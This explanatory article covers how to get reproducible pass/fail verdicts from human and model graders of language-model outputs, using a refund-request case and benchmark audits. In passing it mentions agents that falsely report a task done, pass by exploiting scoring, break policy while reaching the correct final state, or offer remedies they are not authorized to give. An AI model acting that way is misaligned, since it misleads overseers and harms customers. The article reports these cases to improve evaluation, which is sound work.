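# Reproducible pass/fail verdicts on language model outputs

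## What a verdict on a model's output is, and what it means for two graders to agree

An evaluation of a language model, or eval, is a test in which the evaluator gives the model an input and decides whether the output is good enough. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers use evals to compare a new version with the last one and to catch faults before users meet them. Companies that buy these systems and governments that oversee them run evals too. All of them rely on many decisions about individual outputs. If two people grade the same output differently, or the same grading software produces different verdicts on it on two occasions, a change in the pass rate (the share of outputs that pass) may come from the grading rather than the model.

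### The parts of an eval

The vocabulary here largely follows *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which develops Claude. A task is a single test with fixed inputs and stated conditions for success. The output is what the model produces in response, which for a chatbot may be one paragraph. An agent is a model that works through many steps and operates other software, and its output has two parts. The transcript is the full record of what the agent did, including its messages and its calls to other software. The outcome is the final state of the environment the agent worked in. The two can conflict. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation.

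A criterion is one condition that an output must meet, judged on its own, such as "the reply states the correct refund deadline". A rubric is the full written set of criteria and instructions for judging an output. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a rubric slightly more narrowly, as a grading framework developed with domain experts that has discrete scoring levels and explicit criteria for each level. Pass/fail grading has two levels, though some evals also allow the answer "cannot tell" when the information needed to decide is missing. A verdict is the recorded decision on one output.

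A grader is whatever applies the criteria, and there are three kinds:

- A code check is a test run by ordinary software, such as a string match or a database query; it is cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a good answer that arrives in an unexpected form.
- A model grader is a language model, with its prompt and settings, that judges outputs; it copes with free text, but its verdicts can vary and need checking against human ones. The literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge", and sometimes an "autograder".
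- A rater is a person who judges outputs, which is slow and expensive, and raters usually supply the standard for testing the other graders.

One eval can use several graders. In Anthropic's example for a customer-support task, code checks whether the refund went through and whether the agent verified the customer's identity, while a model grader applies a rubric on empathy and clarity.

### A refund request on day 45

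Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase, and a customer asks for one on day 45. The support agent looks up the order, replies that the 30-day period has ended, apologizes, and offers store credit instead of a refund. The rubric's only criterion is that the agent "handled the request well".

Rater A passes the reply because the agent applied the refund rule correctly. Rater B fails it because the shop's policy does not mention store credit and the agent had no authority to offer any. A model grader passes it, with a written explanation that refers only to the polite tone.

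The three graders all read the reply correctly but interpreted "well" differently, and the rubric gives no reason to prefer one interpretation. Rater A and the model grader reached the same verdict for unrelated reasons, so a simple count of matching verdicts would record them as agreeing, even though they might have disagreed if the agent had been curt. Anthropic proposes a test for tasks that catches this case, which is whether two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same pass/fail verdict. If they would not, the task needs rewriting before anyone draws conclusions from its results.

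### Three questions about agreement

Agreement between graders can mean that one grader gives the same output the same verdict each time, that two people give the same verdict, or that a machine grader gives the same verdict as people. A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the others.

A grader is repeatable if it gives the same verdict on the same output under the same conditions. In the reference dictionary of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), the entry *repeatability condition of measurement* (2025) requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeats made within a short time. For a model grader, the equivalent is using the same model version, prompt and settings on the same output. A grader that passes this test may still change its verdict when somebody rewords the prompt. *Three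 Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) treats sensitivity to wording as a separate question, which an evaluator can answer only by varying the wording.

A grader may not give the same verdict twice. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models compare pairs of chatbot conversations three times, with nothing changed between runs. The most consistent model gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. They also point out that existing benchmarks include no data on how consistently their human raters repeat a judgment, although researchers in fields such as essay grading and clinical diagnostics routinely report it.

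Agreement between people is better documented, and it can be low. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six volunteers had scored each message from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to 8.5% of the messages for how well they described what had changed, and to 21% for how well they explained why. A five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than a pass/fail decision, so these percentages do not apply directly to verdicts. Researchers commonly treat the median of such ratings as the truth, which can hide a lot of disagreement. He, Shan and colleagues call this habit the "ground-truth illusion".

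Pooling the ratings also distorts the comparison between model graders and human raters. The median of six ratings is steadier than any one of them because individual raters' quirks partly cancel out. A study that compares the model with the median, but people with one another, gives the model an easier target. To make the scores more comparable, He et al. compared each human rater with the median of the others. By this measure, the best model graders from three earlier software-engineering studies all fell below the human baseline overall, and three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) brought no consistent gain.

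The International Network advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. That would not yet help in the refund case, because the two human raters disagree and the model grader will match one of them whichever verdict it returns.

### Repeatability is not validity

A grader that answers "pass" to every output is perfectly repeatable, since it always gives the same output the same verdict. It is also useless because it lacks validity, meaning that its verdicts do not reflect the quality the eval is meant to measure.

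Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this observation into a pair of measurements. Take an output *x* and edit it to produce *Tx*. Some edits leave the correct verdict as it was, and a valid grader should then keep its verdict *J*. Others change the correct verdict, and a valid grader should then change its own. This gives two probabilities:

- invariance, S = Pr[*J*(*x*) = *J*(*Tx*)], over edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged;
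- responsiveness, R = Pr[*J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*Tx*)], over edits that change it.

If the criterion in the refund case is "the agent applied the 30-day rule correctly", rewording the apology should not change the verdict. But changing the request date from day 45 to day 20 should turn a pass into a fail, because the agent would then have refused a refund the customer was owed. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it should change the verdict, since rewording the apology may alter several sentences while changing the date alters only one number.

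A grader that always answers "pass" has S = 1 and R = 0. Chen and colleagues prove that a grader can have any combination of S and R. Evidence that a grader is stable therefore gives no information about whether it responds to real differences in quality.

Working graders show a milder form of the same fault. Chen and colleagues tested seven model graders on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. At comparable levels of stability, the graders kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Overclaiming is subtle and the edits were small, so graders may well do better on a plain question such as whether a refund was due. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a cruder example among 21 model graders that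 chose the better of two answers. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself across repeated runs, yet it favored answers based on their position.

A verdict can also be invalid because of the task. Anthropic reports that in a simulated flight-booking problem, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the eval as written counted this as a failure. Grading the same output again by the same rule would produce the same wrong verdict.

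### Correct and wrong verdicts

Evaluators count a grader's errors by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, the human verdicts that serve as the standard. Each output falls into one of four cells, one for each combination of verdict and label.

| | Reference label: pass | Reference label: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader's verdict: pass** | correct pass | wrong pass |
| **Grader's verdict: fail** | wrong fail | correct fail |

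Two rates summarize the table, one for each column:

- sensitivity = correct passes ÷ (correct passes + wrong fails), the share of truly passing outputs that the grader passes;
- specificity = correct fails ÷ (correct fails + wrong passes), the share of truly failing outputs that the grader fails.

Medical testing uses the same terms, with a disease in place of a passing output. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply them to model graders and use a grader that passes everything as their extreme case. Its sensitivity is 1, its specificity is 0, and it reports a pass rate of 100% whatever the true rate is.

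Two graders can agree with the reference labels equally often even if only one of them can tell good outputs from bad. If 80 of 100 refund replies deserve to pass, a grader that passes all 100 agrees with the labels 80% of the time. A grader that passes 64 of the 80 good replies and fails 16 of the 20 bad ones also agrees 80% of the time, but its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, so its verdicts help identify the bad replies.

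Lopsided errors also occur in practice. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten required points. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which points each one contained. The grader was wrong on 4.72% of its decisions overall, but it accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. If each point is treated as a pass/fail verdict, the grader's sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity was 89.6%. Nearly all the errors favored the answer, so scores from an eval that used this grader would tend to be too high. Whether that is tolerable depends on the use, since a wrong pass can let a faulty agent through to customers, while a wrong fail sends engineers looking for a fault that does not exist.

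All of these calculations take the reference label as given. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or resolve their disagreement by a procedure fixed in advance. The day-45 reply can't be entered in the table until Raters A and B agree on a label. The model grader's "pass" will count as wrong if they settle on "fail" and correct if they settle on "pass", although its verdict is the same in both cases.

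### The 2023 result that made model graders standard

Model graders became common after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Six models answered MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes comparing the answers in pairs. Norman and colleagues trace the approach to this work and describe its rapid spread into other benchmarks and industry.

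The headline figure depends on whether ties are counted. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 85% of first-turn comparisons, and the raters agreed with each other on 81%; two graders choosing at random would agree on 50%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for random choice. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with the raters about as often as they agreed with each other. Excluding ties cut the number of first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and people from 1,343 to 859, so the 85% describes the clearer cases. The excluded comparisons included those in which GPT-4 reversed its preference when the two answers swapped places, which Zheng and colleagues had counted as ties.

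Later work questioned what agreement on this benchmark shows. Norman and colleagues calculate that correcting for chance agreement reduces the 85% to about 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors that used only the surface form of the two answers could reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, so a grader could match many of those votes without assessing the content. In addition, the 2023 raters chose the better of two answers instead of giving each a pass/fail verdict, and the better of two refund replies may still break the shop's policy.

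## Writing criteria that two readers apply the same way

A task fails Anthropic's test when two domain experts, working independently, reach different verdicts on the same output. The test does not locate the fault, which may lie in the task description, the rubric, or a standard that one expert holds but never wrote down. Anthropic's engineers also check whether the experts could pass the task themselves. The engineers hold the criteria for model graders to the same standard, because vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments.

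*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets out drafting rules that address several of these faults. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of model answers, each with a human-written rubric. Two annotators drafted each rubric separately, working from the instruction alone without seeing any answer. They wrote 2 to 10 items per rubric, each a yes/no question containing exactly one constraint. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts, keeping only the items on which they agreed and removing anything subjective, ambiguous or inessential. Most rubrics ended up with four to six items.

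### One condition that a reader can see

The criterion "The reply is accurate and polite" contains two conditions. A reader who finds a reply accurate but curt must decide which condition matters more, and another reader may decide differently. If each condition is its own criterion, both readers can record that the reply was accurate but not polite, and any remaining disagreement can be traced to one criterion.

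Separate criteria also show the evaluator which ones need work. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software for grading against rubrics. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash graded students' chemistry answers against 27 yes/no criteria and matched the teaching assistants' marks on 81.0% of 819 decisions. Agreement was 96.6% for one criterion about orbital hybridization, but only 45.2% for a criterion labelled "partial_energy_freq", which appears to give credit for a partial explanation. The word "partial" leaves each reader to decide how much is enough. Each criterion had only about 30 answers, so the figures for individual criteria are rough.

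A criterion should also refer to something in the output or in the agent's records. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared automated graders with human raters on essays by learners of English, using a five-level scale whose top grammar level was labeled "native-like". The raters' averaged scores put 36.3% of marks in the top two levels, while each of the three language models tested put at most 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written scale, but they call this explanation exploratory. They propose a rerun, not yet done, with a grammar scale that names observable features and drops "native-like". Another grader in the study, Perplexity's Decider, returns probabilities instead of text. It used the same descriptions and matched the raters' labels about as often as the raters matched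 one another, which is evidence against the explanation.

It is harder to notice what is missing than what is present. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that model graders were close to chance at noticing facts left out of clinical notes, and that listing the facts and checking for each one partly corrected this. "The reply gives the 30-day limit" is therefore a better criterion than "the reply leaves out nothing important".

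### Thresholds, and requirements missing from the task

METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, found a fault in its own tasks. According to Anthropic, agents in several tasks were instructed to optimize something to a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it. The two rules differ only when an agent's score exactly equals the target, which can happen when the agent stops on reaching it. Models that followed the instruction, including Claude, scored lower than models that ignored it and kept optimizing. The grader's rule was already exact, so more precise grading would not have fixed its mismatch with the instructions.

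Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks such as building an operating-system kernel, had a related fault. An audit found that a task's instructions could call for a script without giving a file path, while its tests required the script to be at one particular path, so an agent could write a working script and still fail. Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. Anthropic also says that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model.

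Faults of this kind are common even in carefully built evals. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR revised its main set of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, about a third of the set in total. METR's general reasons were confusing descriptions, tasks that agents could pass by exploiting the scoring, and scoring errors.

Anthropic's rule still allows a task to leave some requirements unstated. Zhang and colleagues let annotators include requirements that follow from the context. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the instruction doesn't mention them. It can be hard to tell these requirements from ones an annotator has added, but the two independent drafts that Zhang and colleagues used offer a workable test. If only one of two annotators derives a requirement from the instruction, it probably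 isn't clear from the instruction. A file path would also fail this test, because nobody could infer it. The evaluator can then add the failed requirement to the task description or drop it from the rubric.

### Criteria first, then trial outputs

Zhang and colleagues hid the answers from their annotators so that the annotators wouldn't fit the criteria to what they had read. Someone who has just read a reply may base a criterion on it instead of on the shop's policy, rewarding goodwill after a gracious offer of store credit or penalizing it after a clumsy one.

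Criteria written this way still need testing on real outputs. Zhang and colleagues checked theirs against held-out answers. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well models clarify computational-science tasks in conversation, tested its rubric by comparing an expert annotator's scores on five cases with the scores its team had agreed to expect. Where the two differed, the team changed the rubric's wording and kept the expected scores. One such change tightened the definition of a half-point for partly capturing the user's intent. The expert then scored 80 cases, and the model grader diverged systematically from the expert only where the rubric was ambiguous. Because only one expert scored the cases, the study does not show whether two experts would have agreed.

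Anthropic also recommends a reference solution for every task, a known working output that passes all the graders. It proves that the task is solvable, and it would expose the Terminal-Bench and METR faults if its author worked only from the task description. An author who had read the tests would put the script where the tests expect it and miss the Terminal-Bench fault.

A reference solution cannot reveal that a grader passes bad outputs, so the evaluator also needs an output that should fail. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found such a fault while preparing an experiment with five model graders. They had every grader score replies written to be clearly good or clearly bad. One criterion came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and a reply met it only by *not* asking the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5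 correctly explained that a reply consisting entirely of questions failed, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed that reply, without an explanation. Both graders passed the good reply too, so a reference solution alone would not have revealed the problem. Wording criteria so that "yes" always describes the desired behavior avoids this kind of error.

### The refund rubric, rewritten

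In the refund case, the agent refused a request made on day 45, apologized and offered store credit. The only criterion was that it "handled the request well". Before replacing that criterion, the shop has to complete the agent's instructions. Suppose they now state that a refund is due if the request arrives no later than the 30th day after purchase, that the agent may offer only remedies listed in the policy, and that a refusal must give the reason and express regret. Five criteria then cover what the shop wants from a reply.

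| Criterion, answered yes or no | Boundary example | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|
| The reply grants a refund if the request came by day 30 and refuses it otherwise. | Granting a refund on day 30 passes; granting one on day 31 fails. | Whether "within 30 days" includes the last day |
| Every remedy that the agent offers is listed in the policy. | "I can offer you store credit" fails; "I can ask a manager whether anything else is possible" passes, because it promises nothing. | Whether an unauthorized goodwill offer is good service or a breach of policy |
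| A refusal includes the 30-day limit as the reason. | "This order is no longer eligible" fails, because the customer cannot tell why. | Whether a correct but unexplained refusal is enough |
| A refusal includes an expression of regret about the refusal itself. | "Sorry for the slow reply" fails, because it concerns something else. | Whether a polite tone in general is enough |
| The order record matches the decision in the reply. | A correct refusal fails if the agent also issued a refund in the system. | Whether to grade the agent's words or what it did |

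On the day-45 reply, all three graders should now answer "no" to the criterion on remedies and "yes" to the rest, assuming the agent issued no refund. Rater A can credit the correct use of the refund rule without excusing the store credit. Rater B's objection now has its own criterion. The model grader can no longer pass the reply for its tone alone, because it has to answer each point separately. The graders may still disagree on whether one "no" should fail the whole reply, which the rule for combining the answers has to settle.

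To resolve the dispute about store credit, the shop had to decide that offering it was a breach, not just improve the wording. If it had decided to let agents make small goodwill offers, a criterion allowing them would have produced just as much agreement but the opposite verdict.

### Wordings on which graders disagree

Graders disagree more on some types of criterion than on others. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by three AI research tools answering 65 questions about AI research. The two graders applied 931 yes/no criteria, written by experienced researchers, to each tool's reports. They disagreed on 600 of the resulting 2,793 pairs of verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch then sorted the criteria by keyword.

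| Type of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

The high rate for critical analysis fits the advice about observable evidence, since a grader has to decide whether an assessment of strengths and limitations is good enough. Two other results fit the advice less well. The quantitative criteria had the highest rate of all, which suggests that a number doesn't necessarily make a criterion clear, though this is based on only 30 pairs of verdicts. The rate for depth was low, even though depth sounds no easier to observe than critical analysis.

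Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the categories overlap and that the figures do not show that rewriting a criterion would help. Part of the disagreement also comes from Gemini being the more lenient grader, since in 75% of the conflicts it passed the item and Claude failed it. A clearer criterion might not reduce that leniency.

Fox and colleagues more directly compare grading with and without a written rubric. The task was to grade how serious it would be for a clinical note to omit a given fact. Without a rubric, two frontier models reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a rubric that separated critical, supporting and peripheral facts, two models reached 0.662.

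The rubric accounts for only part of the increase. The graders without a rubric were successive models from one family, judging 171 items, while those with the rubric came from different families and judged 683. Fox and colleagues also compared one family's grades with and without the rubric and found a kappa of only 0.39, so the rubric changed what the grades meant as well as how well they agreed. Both runs with the rubric graded more severely than either model did without it.

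People could apply the rubric too. A clinician with no part in the study graded 12 findings without seeing the existing grades, matching 9 exactly and missing 3 by one grade. A physician author regraded 20 others. Across all 32 findings, 25 of the new grades matched the existing ones and the other 7 differed by one grade. The sample is small, but it suggests that the rubric's wording gave a new reader most of what they needed to apply it.

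### Experiments that changed the rubric

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) changed the rubrics for two older model graders, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and compared the results with existing human scores. The tasks included grading school essays and judging how well a model had followed instructions. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders rank the same outputs in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

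Judging each criterion in a separate call to the model had the largest effect. On the instruction-following tasks, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.167 when it answered all the yes/no questions together and 0.464 when it answered them one at a time. Llama's rose from 0.166 to 0.445. In the combined calls, both graders were strongly biased toward "yes". On essays, the gains were smaller, and separate calls did better in most comparisons but not all.

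Adding context and three example essays to the separate calls raised GPT-4o's agreement further on every essay trait, for instance from 0.452 to 0.554 for word choice in one set of essays. They lowered Llama's agreement on that trait from 0.547 to 0.507. They made little difference to either model on the instruction-following tasks. Huynh and colleagues note that the examples for those tasks came with different questions from the ones being graded, whereas the example essays answered the same assignment under the same rubric. A borderline refund reply is likely to be a more useful example if it illustrates the criterion the grader is applying.

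Explaining the examples may also matter. The original essay rubrics came with 10 to 18 examples, and cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on two essay sets and raised it on a third. Only the two sets where agreement fell had explanations attached to their examples. The refund table therefore gives reasons for some of its boundary cases.

The evidence on complexity is weaker because Huynh and colleagues did not vary complexity independently. On the essay set with the most complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o usually agreed better with people when it scored separate traits. On the two sets with simpler overall rubrics, its single overall score agreed with people better than most of its trait scores did. They infer that splitting a rubric helps when the original judgment is complicated and can add needless work otherwise.

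Examples and context often raise agreement, so when a study rewrites unclear criteria and finds more agreement, the extra text alone may explain the gain. Han and Kim controlled for this. An editing model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split each rubric into smaller criteria. Five graders (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) then applied these criteria to a set of trial outputs. The editor rewrote the criteria on which the graders disagreed most, adding pairs of passing and failing examples where the trial outputs supplied them. In the control condition, the same editor rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest, under the same rule for examples. No human labels guided the edits.

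On SummEval, a collection of news summaries scored by experts, agreement among the graders rose from 0.577 with the original rubric to 0.646, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which suits more than two graders. Agreement was also 0.074 higher than in the control condition, so the choice of criteria mattered and the extra text explains little of the gain. The study found no detectable change in the graders' agreement with the experts, as Kendall's tau changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

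The other two datasets gave null results. On HealthBench, agreement among graders fell by 0.012 and agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, neither significant after correction for multiple tests. On USR, a set of scored dialogue replies, agreement among graders rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the smallest effect that would count, and agreement with people barely changed. Han and Kim offer several possible explanations. The edits changed only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the graded items, and physicians have limited agreement with each other on that benchmark. On USR, the graders already agreed well on several qualities, and the dataset is small. The study's design could not distinguish between these explanations.

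Two other results count against simple rules for writing criteria. Splitting the SummEval rubric into a list without rewriting anything slightly lowered agreement among the graders, from 0.577 to 0.556. The control condition hardly changed agreement among graders, but on all three datasets graders agreed with people slightly more in that condition than with the targeted edits (each difference was compatible with zero).

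In the refund case, for example, an editor who sees only that graders disagree about store credit could write "goodwill offers are acceptable" or "goodwill offers are a breach". Either sentence would make the graders agree, but their disagreement doesn't show which one matches the shop's policy. Han and Kim advise using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what each criterion should mean. The *SCICONVBENCH* team followed much the same order when it fixed the expected scores before revising the wording.

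### Whether narrow criteria leave out what matters

An evaluator can always get readers to agree more by grading fewer qualities of the output. For example, two readers will agree on whether a refund reply contains the number 30, but they will learn little about the reply by checking. The objection to narrow criteria is that they encourage evaluators to leave out the qualities that are hardest to write down, which are often the ones users care about.

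METR's *Research Update* (2025) supports the objection with evidence from software. AI agents worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR ran the tests that accompanied the human programmer's solution to each task, which the agents had not seen, and then reviewed a sample of the submissions by hand, judging each as a whole. According to the study's summary on the forum LessWrong, *METR Research Update*, the agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general code quality. Automatic scoring could therefore overstate how useful the agents were, although 18 tasks are too few to estimate precisely by how much.

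Huynh and colleagues' instruction-following results also give the objection some support. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.536 when both gave a single overall score and 0.464 when both answered separate questions. Splitting a judgment therefore does not guarantee higher agreement, although the two figures use different human scores and so do not show that the overall score was more valid. Huynh and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is counting every "yes" equally, when people reading the whole output give some requirements more weight.

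But METR's tests were incomplete, which is a different fault from being narrow. An evaluator can write separate conditions for test coverage and formatting, and can break down much of code quality in the same way. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that narrow criteria can capture what people value when the right people choose the criteria. They asked models to judge which of two answers was better, using rubrics written either by people or by the models themselves. They report a 27% gap in accuracy in favor of the human-written rubrics, even though both kinds broke the task into separate checks. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed the unstated requirements that human experts put first.

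This answers the objection only if somebody looks for missing criteria, because readers can agree closely on the existing ones even when others are missing. METR found the gap by judging whole submissions alongside the tests, and a shop could do the same with a sample of replies. Suppose a reply meets all five refund criteria but puts the refusal after six paragraphs of pleasantries, and an experienced support manager would never send it. The manager's reason can become a sixth criterion, such as "the decision appears in the first two sentences", once the agent's instructions include the same requirement. If the manager can't give a reason that a colleague would apply the same way, the shop can record the overall judgment as a separate human score, so that the lower agreement on it stays visible.

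## Checks done by code, and when they reject good work

The shop's database already records some of what the refund rubric covers, such as the purchase and request dates and whether the agent issued a refund, so a few lines of code can check those items. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, and model graders where code can't do the job or the task needs more flexibility.

### Matching an answer

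A matching check compares the model's final answer, as a string of characters, with a stored reference answer and returns "match" or "no match". An exact comparison rejects "1,200" when the reference is "1200", so evaluators first normalize both strings, for instance by converting them to lower case, trimming spaces and removing commas from numbers.

Each of these steps discards a difference that the evaluator considers irrelevant but that sometimes matters. Code that strips all punctuation turns "1.5" into "15" and "-5" into "5". Code that searches a longer reply for the phrase "30 days" fails a refund reply that says "thirty days" and passes one that says "you have 30 days from today", which is the wrong rule. Matching works best when the question has one short answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, and the task specifies the format.

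### Numeric tolerance

A tolerance check reads a number and returns a pass if it is close enough to the reference value. Anthropic mentions a grader that penalized "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". A short rule avoids this. Let *r* be the reference value, *x* the model's answer and *d* the number of decimal places that the task asks for. The answer passes if

|*x* − *r*| ≤ 0.5 × 10^(−*d*)

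The answer may differ from the reference by at most half a unit in the last requested decimal place. If the task asks for two places, the tolerance is 0.005. With a reference of 96.124991, an answer of 96.12 differs by 0.004991 and passes. An answer of 96.13 differs by 0.005009 and correctly fails, because the reference rounds to 96.12.

The task has to fix *d*, the number of decimal places. If the code counted the decimal places in the answer instead, a model could reply "96" and pass with a tolerance of 0.5. The code also needs a tiny extra allowance, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly and an answer right on the boundary could land on either side.

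A rule that compares numbers to a fixed number of decimal places can still give the wrong verdict. With two decimal places, it accepts 0.00 for a true value of 0.004, which may matter a great deal if the number is a probability. It rejects 0.9612 where the reference is 96.12 percent, so the task must also state the unit. It also rejects correct answers that differ by more than rounding, so if the calculation involves chance, the tolerance must allow for the variation between correct runs.

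### Unit tests

A unit test runs part of a program on chosen inputs and passes if the program behaves as expected. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, applies such tests. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue reported and fixed in an open-source Python project. One set of tests fails on the original code and passes once the issue is fixed. A second set passes both before and after the fix, and catches damage to other functions. The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and its patch (theproposed change to the code) must pass all of them.

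The tests come from the human programmer's fix, so they can depend on choices that another programmer would have no reason to make. In one problem, the fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function, but its name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails before the tests check what it does.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The tests enforced implementation details in 35.5% of the 138, as with `get_annotation`, and checked for functions that the task description left out in 18.8%. The share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only problems that a strong model had struggled with. The faulty problems it found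 make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Human reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, which could let an incomplete fix pass rather than reject a correct one.

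### Checks of final state

A state check compares what the agent left behind, such as files, settings or database records, with a stored description of the correct result, and returns a pass if they match. It does not assess the agent's written response. In Anthropic's refund example, the ticket must have the status "resolved" and the refund the status "processed".

Such a check rejects good work when more than one end state is acceptable and the evaluator stored only one. This probably happened when Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy. The task came from tau2-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations and scores them by comparing the final database with a stored result. A better solution for the customer would presumably have left different records. The evaluator could store a second acceptable result, but would first have to decide whether using a loophole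 is good service or violates what the airline intended.

State checks can also pass bad work. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing also passes. TauBench, an earlier benchmark in the same family, counted empty responses as successes. Records left over from a previous attempt can also let bad work pass, which is one reason to start every attempt from a clean environment.

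An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who studied tau2-bench's airline tasks and found that 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

### Checks of actions taken

An action check reads the log of the agent's calls to other software and returns a pass if the required calls are there, or if forbidden ones are absent. Anthropic's refund example requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, a refund of no more than 100, and a confirmation message. The check should also read the response to each call, because a call that returned an error changed nothing.

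Evaluators often make code checks too prescriptive. According to Anthropic, they commonly want to require particular tool calls in a particular sequence, but agents regularly find valid approaches that the evaluators did not foresee. For example, a sequence check might fail an agent for looking up a customer's order before verifying the customer's identity, even though the agent may have done nothing wrong.

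### CORE-Bench, from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data, gets the code to run, and answers questions about the results. In late 2025 the benchmark's developers reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. A week later they reported 95% for the same model in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Two separate changes produced the increase.

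The first involved the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it, and not the grading. The developers had run the model in their own harness, but it scored 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They do not know why the difference was so large. One of their guesses is that the newer Claude models are better tuned to Claude Code, since the older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better in the original harness.

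The second change, from 78% to 95%, came from correcting the grading, in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had found several faults. To set the tolerance for each answer, the developers had run each task three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run 19 times out of 20. By the standard formula, three runs give an interval of about five standard deviations on either side of their average. When all three runs returned the same number, the standard deviation was zero and the interval shrank to a single point, so a correct answer that differed in a distant decimal place failed. Using the larger of the interval and the rounding tolerance above would prevent this.

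Other tasks had descriptions with more than one valid reading. In all, the developers regraded eight tasks by hand and marked the model's answers correct. They removed a ninth because the paper's code downloaded a dataset from an address that no longer worked.

The harness therefore accounts for 36 points of the reported rise, and the grading corrections for 17. The 17 points apply only to the stronger setup. The old harness scored 42% with the uncorrected grading, and the developers do not report what it would have scored with the corrections.

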